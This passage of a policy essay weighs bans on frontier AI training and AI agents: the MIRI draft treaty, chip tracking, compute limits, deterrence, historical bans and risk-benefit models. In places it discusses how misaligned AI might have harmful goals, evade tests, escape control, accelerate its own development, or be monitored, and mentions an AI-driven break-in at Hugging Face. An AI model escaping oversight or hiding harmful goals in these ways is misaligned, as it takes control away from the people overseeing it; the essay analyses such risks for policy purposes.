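Aguirre makes the strongest claim about the benefits people would keep. He argues in *Close the Gates* that systems below his proposed limits can provide nearly all the benefits humanity really wants, with safer and more transparent designs. These capability limits would stop developers from going much beyond the general-purpose models of September 2024, but they would not by themselves forbid an agent that ran on a weaker model. His claim therefore bears directly on a ban on frontier AI, and only indirectly on a restriction of agency.

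Developers have since gone well past that frontier, so the claim is easier to test. OpenAI's Astra is very good at finding security flaws, and the hospital would benefit from finding its own before criminals do. Aguirre could answer that this benefit is double-edged, as he thinks many benefits of superhuman AI are, because the hospital needs such a powerful model for defense partly in case attackers get an equally powerful one. That answer is good for cybersecurity but weaker for medicine, where the value of a better treatment doesn't depend on what anyone else has.

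Aguirre proposes that humanity develop superhuman systems later, carefully and by common decision, for benefits that really do require them. This would delay those benefits, and people who die in the meantime would miss them entirely. The number of such people depends on how much sooner the more capable systems would find treatments than narrow or non-agentic ones, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

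The cost of restricting agency is easier to estimate because it is mostly the cost of the people who have to step in. When AI advises a doctor or suggests a drug trial, somebody would probably check the advice anyway, so a rule requiring this would change little. With an approval after every 20 steps, the hospital's agent would lose 25 minutes on each repair. At the same rate, a firm that repaired the systems of 1,000 hospitals every night would need about 52 engineers on eight-hour night shifts, while an unrestricted competitor might need only a few to watch for alarms.

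## Whether a ban on frontier development could be enforced

A ban on frontier AI would give laboratories and states a reason to cheat, because one that kept training while everyone else stopped might gain an enormous advantage. Human approval of AI agents' work has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since a company that pays engineers to give it will lose customers to one that secretly skips it, unless somebody catches the cheat. Advocates of a ban think governments could detect secret training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, and the buildings that hold them are hard to hide.

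In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that a ban could be enforced because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips and the largest data centres are hard to hide. He runs ControlAI, the group that wrote the British bill. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and most of the designs come from the American company NVIDIA. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images.

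Smaller sites are much harder to find because they use far less power. The H100, an NVIDIA chip that treaty drafters use as a unit of measurement, draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 H100s draws 70 megawatts before cooling and needs its own transmission lines, while 16 H100s draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan for an enforceable ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on training compute, but the MIRI draft explains in far more detail how states would check on one another. The United States and China would join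 first. Both would have to consent to every major decision, and a technical body would do the daily work.

The central rule is a ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times the proposed limit. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limit for retraining an existing model would be lower, at 10²³ operations. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities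 before training it.

To enforce these limits, governments would track the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a site open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to list the chips and move them to these sites, though owners could keep using them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the monitored sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power, and rerun a sample of the declared computations. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training needs much faster connections than inference (running a finished model), so slow cables would prevent training but still let people use existing AI.

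An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training, so a run of C operations takes about C / (N × 10¹⁵) seconds on N chips. The last column of the table gives the draft's timetable for finding clusters of each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²³ (retraining limit) | Time to reach 10²⁴ (limit for new models) | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
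| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 12 days | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 10 weeks | 2 years | Year 2 |

A hidden cluster could reach the limit for training new models, 10²⁴ operations, at about the time the authorities arrived. But that limit is far below today's frontier. The largest known runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 hidden chips would need 16 years to complete one. The limit on retraining is much weaker, because a cheat could reach it before the authorities arrived, whatever the size of the cluster.

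The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build a dangerous model without exceeding the compute limit. The restrictions cover work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers and check where former researchers in these areas now work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

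Tracking a few hundred people is feasible, but many democracies would find it hard to accept, and American courts might not allow a ban on publishing the research. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates free speech. The drafters admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that a race to superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built, which would threaten freedom more.

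Suspicious sites would be subject to challenge inspections. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. States would continue to spy on each other and would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to approve each challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no country can block an inspection alone because stopping one takes a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in that treaty's first 25 years. The MIRI draft would work better with the same voting rule, but the United States and China would be less likely to sign it.

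If a state suspected another of cheating, it could demand an explanation within five days. Confirmed violations could lead to extra monitoring, loss of hardware or sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in a country that had never joined, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the two countries most able to build superintelligence do.

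Other governments would also have little time to respond. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about two months. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen that to perhaps a decade. The draft leaves this out because people would lose the AI they already use.

### Better algorithms need less compute

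A fixed compute limit becomes less strict every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would in three years achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, slightly more than the estimated compute behind GPT-4. Governments could keep lowering the limits. But to get the same protection as a 16-chip limit gives now, they would need a limit of about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three, when they would have to monitor home computers.

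Progress may also have accelerated. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct next token. A loss of 0.7 roughly means that the model gives the right token a 50% chance. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

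A compute limit would stop gains from more compute but not gains from better methods, so it matters a great deal for a ban which of them caused this jump. A plot of loss against release date cannot separate the two. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research and extra compute at once. If so, the jump is partly a one-off and the usual threefold estimate may still be about right. Broader measures of capability also don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output.

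Pachocki proposes "common limits" based partly on loss, which developers would not cross until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would not become looser as algorithms improved, because it depends on what training achieves. But loss is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150. Their average losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60, so the second model looks more advanced. Measuring loss per letter would fix this.

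Kaplan (2026) notes a problem that is harder to fix in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which is that pretraining loss takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn much of what makes them useful as agents. Satellites cannot measure loss either, so inspectors would need access to the model itself.

The draft treaty's ban on research is meant to deal with faster progress by slowing the improvement in algorithms, rather than by repeatedly lowering the compute limits. The ban is the most intrusive part of the draft, but it is essential because a treaty that limited only compute might work for a few years at the old pace of progress, and for less time if the pace has really increased. Miotti also accepts that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and concludes that governments have to act before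 then.

### Released models stay in circulation

A government can stop a company from selling a model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people from using models that are already public.

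An agreement that included China could still stop the next open-weight release, because open-weight models also come from large training runs. The same limits would apply to the next version of Kimi as to the next version of Claude. Models already released would then improve only through retraining and better software around them. But 16 unmonitored chips could reach the retraining limit in ten weeks, and a lot of useful retraining would be legal because it takes far less compute than the limit.

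The three-month gap is mainly a reason not to delay a ban. A worldwide ban that took effect today would leave everyone with models about as good as the best public ones of early September. If it took effect a year from now, the models left in circulation would probably be much more capable, and some might be dangerous enough to defeat the ban's purpose.

### A national ban may hand the lead to rivals

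The American and British bills would not bind a laboratory in China. Amodei calls a halt infeasible partly because an authoritarian state might keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Raschka's figure suggests that it would now take about three months, at least for publicly available models.

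But catching up is easier than pulling ahead. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took three months in Tennessee would take about three and a half years at the Chinese site. A ban would also leave China with no new American models to learn from.

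This advantage would not last. If algorithms improved threefold every year, China could make up for a fourteenfold shortage of compute in about two and a half years, even if it built nothing new. Chinese developers could also combine several sites, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. The United States would therefore probably lose its lead within months of a ban, but China might need years to get far beyond where the Americans had stopped.

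Whether that makes a national ban foolish depends on what the United States could negotiate in the meantime. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests starting with smaller steps, in which the two countries would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. Nuclear arms control developed in roughly this way. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. The two governments have since agreed to talk, which is some progress but far from a halt.

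### Agents are harder to police than training runs

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could therefore download an open-weight model that large and run it as an agent. Nobody could tell from the cluster's electricity use whether the model was answering its owner's questions or acting on its own.

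Governments would have more success enforcing a ban against companies that sell agents. Most commercial agents run in large data centres, whose owners could check what customers were doing. Many AI companies already monitor use of their models for signs that somebody is designing a biological weapon. Banks and websites can also refuse to deal with unidentified agents. A ban on selling agents could work about as well as most other product rules, but a ban on running them would mainly affect people who obey the law, so a hospital might have to give up its repair agent while the criminals attacking it kept theirs.

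The limit on training would help by stopping the models available for home-made agents from becoming much more capable. But the agents that already exist create a problem for the MIRI draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so they concentrated on monitoring training. That judgement is now out of date. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, concludes that AI is already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. He also thinks it has become more likely that AI could keep accelerating its own development even with a fixed amount of compute.

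An agreement signed today would have to prevent agents in monitored data centres from doing forbidden research. Inspectors checking the agents' work would have to distinguish an agent improving a training method from millions of others writing ordinary software. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

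In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect fear of sabotage to restrain states even without a treaty. Suppose China saw that the United States was close to building superintelligence. China would have a reason to sabotage the project first, because the United States might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate China. China could hack into a training run or, in the extreme, attack the data centre. The United States would therefore have a reason not to try building superintelligence.

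They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they say states should make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and give rivals sufficient visibility into what happens inside. They rely on non-proliferation against terrorists, with governments tracking advanced chips, companies protecting their models from theft, and developers blocking malicious uses.

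Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary pauses by industry because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. A company's pause does not change what its own government wants or give a rival government a reason to stop. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 were consistent with this argument, since they were meant to improve the company's own safety measures, not to restrain anyone else. But the objection does not apply to the MIRI draft, which would bind governments.

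Deterrence is weak mainly because states have not agreed what would justify an attack. An AI project can become dangerous without any event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, and a rival might not see the decisive progress at all if it came from better algorithms in an existing data centre. A state could start a war over an ordinary model by attacking too early, or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one. The MIRI draft also ultimately relies on the threat of force, but it gives both sides an agreed threshold for computing operations and a way to check compliance before anyone attacks.

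### What made earlier bans hold or fail

In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to voluntary limits on research with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The limits included a ban on some experiments with dangerous pathogens and toxin genes. They largely held because few laboratories could do the work, most of those laboratories needed public funding, and weakened bacteria made most experiments safer. Funding agencies relaxed the rules within a few years, as evidence of safety accumulated. But the Soviet military used genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme.

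Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although the United Nations declaration against it is not binding and the United States has no federal ban. Dozens of countries do forbid it. Their bans have been easy to enforce because cloning is unreliable and has no military use, almost nobody wants it, and most people who want children have better options.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best example of a ban on something people wanted. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and could profit from selling the replacements. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Cheating could also be detected by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical and later traced much of it to eastern China.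 The authorities there acted, and emissions fell.

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspection system. The Soviet Union had signed it but secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth in 1992. Aguirre lists advanced biological weapons among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop or to stop advancing, but the Soviet Union kept developing them.

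The scores below are rough judgements. A 2 makes a ban easier to enforce and a 0 makes it harder.

| What the ban covers | Easy to detect | Good substitutes | Little military value | Few actors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky recombinant DNA experiments | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Mostly held, then relaxed |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Has held so far |
| Ozone-damaging chemicals | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Held, with one major known breach |
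| Biological weapons | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The Soviet Union broke it for years |
| Frontier AI training | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| AI agents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

A ban on frontier training would be as enforceable as the ban on ozone-damaging chemicals in terms of detection and number of actors, because training takes huge data centres and only a few companies can do it. Training would become harder to detect if better algorithms kept reducing the computing power it needs. Existing models and specialist AI could partly substitute for new frontier models. But frontier AI has very high military value, an obstacle that none of the three bans that held had to overcome.

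Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. They have enormous military value, but making them takes rare materials and large plants, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept many countries from acquiring them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built them anyway, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. A ban on frontier training that worked equally well would be a remarkable achievement, but it would fail the drafters' standard that nobody anywhere may build a superintelligence even once.

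A ban on agents would be even harder to enforce than a ban on biological weapons. Agents are useful to almost every business as well as to armies, and anyone with a few good chips and a downloaded model can run one in private. An inspector in 1979 could at least have tested a suspicious laboratory for anthrax, but finding 16 chips in an office today would not show a violation, because the MIRI draft allows them.

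## How much risk would justify a ban

A ban on frontier training that held no better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty might still be worth having, but only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh whatever people lost while it lasted.

Let p_m be the chance of a catastrophe if governments allow development and manage the risk, and p_b the chance if they attempt a ban. Let L be the loss in a catastrophe, and B the benefit that people forgo because of the ban. On expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, the ban is better when

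(p_m − p_b) × L > B.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a ten-year ban would forgo 2 units of benefit a year, or 20 in total. The ban is then justified only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points (20/1,000). Cutting it from 5% to 4% would prevent 10 units of harm on average, which is too little to justify the ban, while cutting it from 5% to 1% would prevent 40, which is enough. Different estimates of the harm or the forgone benefit could reverse either result.

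| Change to the example | Cut needed | From 5% to 4% | From 5% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | Fails | Passes |
| L is 10,000 units | 0.2 points | Passes | Passes |
| L is 400 units | 5 points | Fails | Fails |
| The ban lasts 1 year | 0.2 points | Passes | Passes |
| The ban lasts 30 years | 6 points | Fails | Fails |

Much of the disagreement about L is over which people to count. If all future generations count, L may be so large that almost any cut in risk justifies almost any ban. Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot use this argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

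*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a single state's own interest when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy.

### The risk that remains under a ban

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne calls prohibition a "sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control of AI. That amounts to setting p_b at zero. But someone may secretly break a ban, and even a ban that everyone obeys may later end.

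Say there is a 20% chance that a secret project breaks the ten-year ban, and that such a project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe because it is less careful. Otherwise the ban holds, development resumes after ten years, and the risk is 5% as before. Then p_b is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5%, or 6%, which is worse than having no ban. If research during those ten years cut the later risk to 1%, p_b would be 2.8%, and the ban would narrowly pass.

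Apart from the value of the extra years people live before any catastrophe, a temporary ban is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the later risk. A permanent ban avoids the later risk but loses 2 units every year. Even if it worked perfectly, it could save only 5% of 1,000 units, or 50, and the losses would exceed that after 25 years.

A ban can also make AI more dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists several ways this could happen. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended, and people would have had no practice living with weaker systems.

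This weakens a common argument for a ban. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. In the example above, a 10% chance would justify a ban that reduced it to 5%, but not one that reduced it only to 9%.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The units in the example are invented. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones replaces them with economists' estimates of what people will pay to stay alive. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year.

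Suppose each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected loss from another year of use is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so using AI for another year is worth the risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, and people should not use AI at all. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

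As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars, so at some point they should stop using AI that risks extinction. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

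In a second model, people run the risk only once, when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

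When γ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth adds little to the life of somebody who is already comfortable. Longer life is different because people trade one chance of dying for another. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances. If γ is 2 or 3, which Jones thinks more plausible, a government that expected AI to produce wealth but few cures should accept a risk of only a few percent.

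Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. A planner acting for everyone, with a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, may refuse AI that can do all human work unless the risk of extinction can fall to zero. This result can reverse if satisfaction has no upper limit.

*The A.I. Dilemma* compares using AI with a permanent ban that carries no risk from AI, so p_b is zero. Jones acknowledges that it might be better to wait until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) lets society pause first, and in the results from its corrected code, a pause is best under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the table allows.

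Governments could also make managed development safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Across simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged more than 8% of GDP a year. That much safety spending might make p_m far lower than it is today. A ban should have to be better than the best managed alternative that governments would actually adopt, which may be much worse than the best one they could afford.

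### How long to wait

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing. If people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, launching it at once increases their life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The limit is about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

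Those figures compare launching now with never launching, so they don't support launching now if waiting would make it safer. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety research reduces it by a tenth every year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die of other causes in that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, which offsets about 1.25 points of that reduction. Bostrom calculates that people should wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. They should wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and not at all if it starts at 5%. Without any safety progress, people should launch at once unless the risk is above the 97% limit.

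He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He advises moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which is almost the opposite of a ban on development.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds that an early pause is usually better. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The value of a month's pause is

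m × A − w,

where m is how much a month of research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the existing model for that month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386. At the start, a month of pause is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so it removes roughly a twelfth of the danger. From about month 16 a pause at the usual level of safety research makes things worse, because the existing model is already dangerous and little danger lies ahead for new knowledge to prevent. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and every pause adds risk.

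In this scenario, a one-year pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The 75% figure and the productivity of safety research are both judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the result depends on those judgements.

The two models give different advice partly because they make different assumptions about when the danger arises. Bostrom assumes it comes at launch, so researchers can study a finished system in reasonable safety before then. Gan counts the danger from every model built along the way. An unreleased model did most of the Hugging Face break-in, which makes Gan's assumption look more realistic. But Gan finds that a later pause, starting around month nine, is slightly better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. Amodei's argument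 that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. Counting future generations would raise L much more than it would raise the harm from a few years' delay, so it would favour a longer wait. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant objected that society obviously should not base its decisions on the interests of existing people. The reply was that voters and governments usually consider even fewer people, since they care relatively little about foreigners.

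### Precaution

Under an expected-value approach, neither side has the burden of proof. Each side gives its best estimates, and the policy with the higher expected value is chosen. Many supporters of a ban think this is the wrong way to decide, because the probabilities are unknown and no one would survive an extinction to learn from it.

Supporters of a ban can appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Regulators must still show that there is a threat and that the measure is cost-effective. A stronger version forbids an activity until those who want to pursue it prove it safe, which puts the whole burden of proof on developers.

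Browne uses the first nuclear test, in 1945, to argue for something like the stronger version. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. AI developers have no such calculation, and leading scientists warn that nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than people.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself, because every option carries risk. A government that had to prove an action safe before taking it could not ban AI, because a ban might let a less careful state build superintelligence first, or delay a cure for cancer by ten years.

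Supporters can answer that extinction, unlike a mistaken ban, cannot be reversed. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle of precaution against catastrophes, provided that governments also consider the downsides of the precautions. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a ban does permanent harm to people who die waiting for a cure, and Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. Irreversibility is a good reason to give extinction a very large L, but a government still needs some estimate of p_b.

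Precaution can also require less than a ban. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence of a catastrophic danger calls for "structured evidence-seeking, not dismissal". They advise regulators not to demand the same quality of evidence for loss of control as for simpler risks, because evidence about loss of control is harder to get.

### Fixed limits

A government could instead set a maximum tolerable risk, as British regulators do for chemical plants, and forbid anything above it. If the evidence doesn't show which side of the limit a system is on, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 1% and the evidence is consistent with any risk between 0.1% and 10%. Developers must stop if they have to show that the risk is below the limit, but they can carry on if the regulator has to show that it is above.

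Gan examines an AI Futures Project proposal to cap the risk of existential catastrophe from each frontier company, for example at 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors. Even under that cap, if three companies used their full allowance for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%.

Even a limit that loose may be impossible to keep. In Gan's scenario, the limit is about 1.6% a month for each company, and without safety research the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all available computing power, they would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. The developers have 30 months, counting 18 months of development and the 12 months before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short,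 and the government has to break its limit or lose its lead.

Using a fixed limit also means ignoring the alternatives. If p_m is 5%, p_b is 3% and the limit is 1%, both policies exceed it, but the government still has to choose one.

### Consent

A third rule is that nobody may impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it. Under this rule, developers must persuade the public as well as the experts, which is why the Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a separate condition. Growiec and Prettner give a reason for this rule. They expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to deploy the most powerful AI, and think these people may be far more willing than the average person to risk extinction.

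*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Americans cannot consent to the risk on behalf of everyone else, but if everyone exposed to it had to agree, one person could block the technology forever.

People who would die during a ban have not consented to the ban either. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should accept larger gambles for higher living standards. But people may not want to take the risks that these models imply they should. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, aged 58, worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65 and calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A government that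 took consent seriously would have to ask people what they want, and tell them what harm waiting might cause as well as what harm it might prevent.

### Why estimates of catastrophe differ

The AI Futures Project's 75% is unusually high. Gan also cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and the averages were above 10%.

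Some of this gap exists because the estimates cover different scenarios. The 75% is the chance of permanently losing control if companies develop AI at full speed, while a forecast for the whole century also covers futures in which governments slow them down. The same person could consistently give 75% for the first and 25% for the second.

People who answer the same question can give very different estimates because a catastrophe takes several steps. Developers have to build a capable enough system, it has to have harmful goals, tests have to miss those goals, the system has to escape control, and people have to fail to recover. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. Neither 80% nor 50% is absurd for any one step, and there are no past catastrophes to show which is closer.

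A government that has to act on conflicting risk estimates should weigh all of them rather than pick the most common one. If half of the experts it trusts say 1% and half say 20%, and it has no reason to prefer either group, it should use 10.5%. High estimates from a minority of experts can therefore justify expensive precautions.

But p_m alone cannot justify a ban. In the example at the start, someone who thinks a ban would cut the risk from 5% to 1% should support it, while someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 50% to 49% should oppose it, even though their estimate of the risk without a ban is ten times as high. Surveys that only ask experts how dangerous AI is don't measure how much a ban would reduce the risk. A government would learn more by also asking them how dangerous AI would be under a particular ban, given its likely leaks and end date.

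## Options that combine limits with managed development

A government can forbid a few of the most dangerous activities, or limit how fast AI improves, and manage the rest. This may appeal to someone who expects people to evade a full ban but does not trust companies to manage the risk alone. Most of the serious American proposals of late 2026 take some form of this approach. They differ in what they forbid, and in whether a company, an outside evaluator or an official decides.

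### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls his version pacing. Under the approach he described in September, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He came to this view because AI was speeding up its own development, perhaps faster than people could learn to control the results, and because the break-in at Hugging Face suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do.

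The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in this order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
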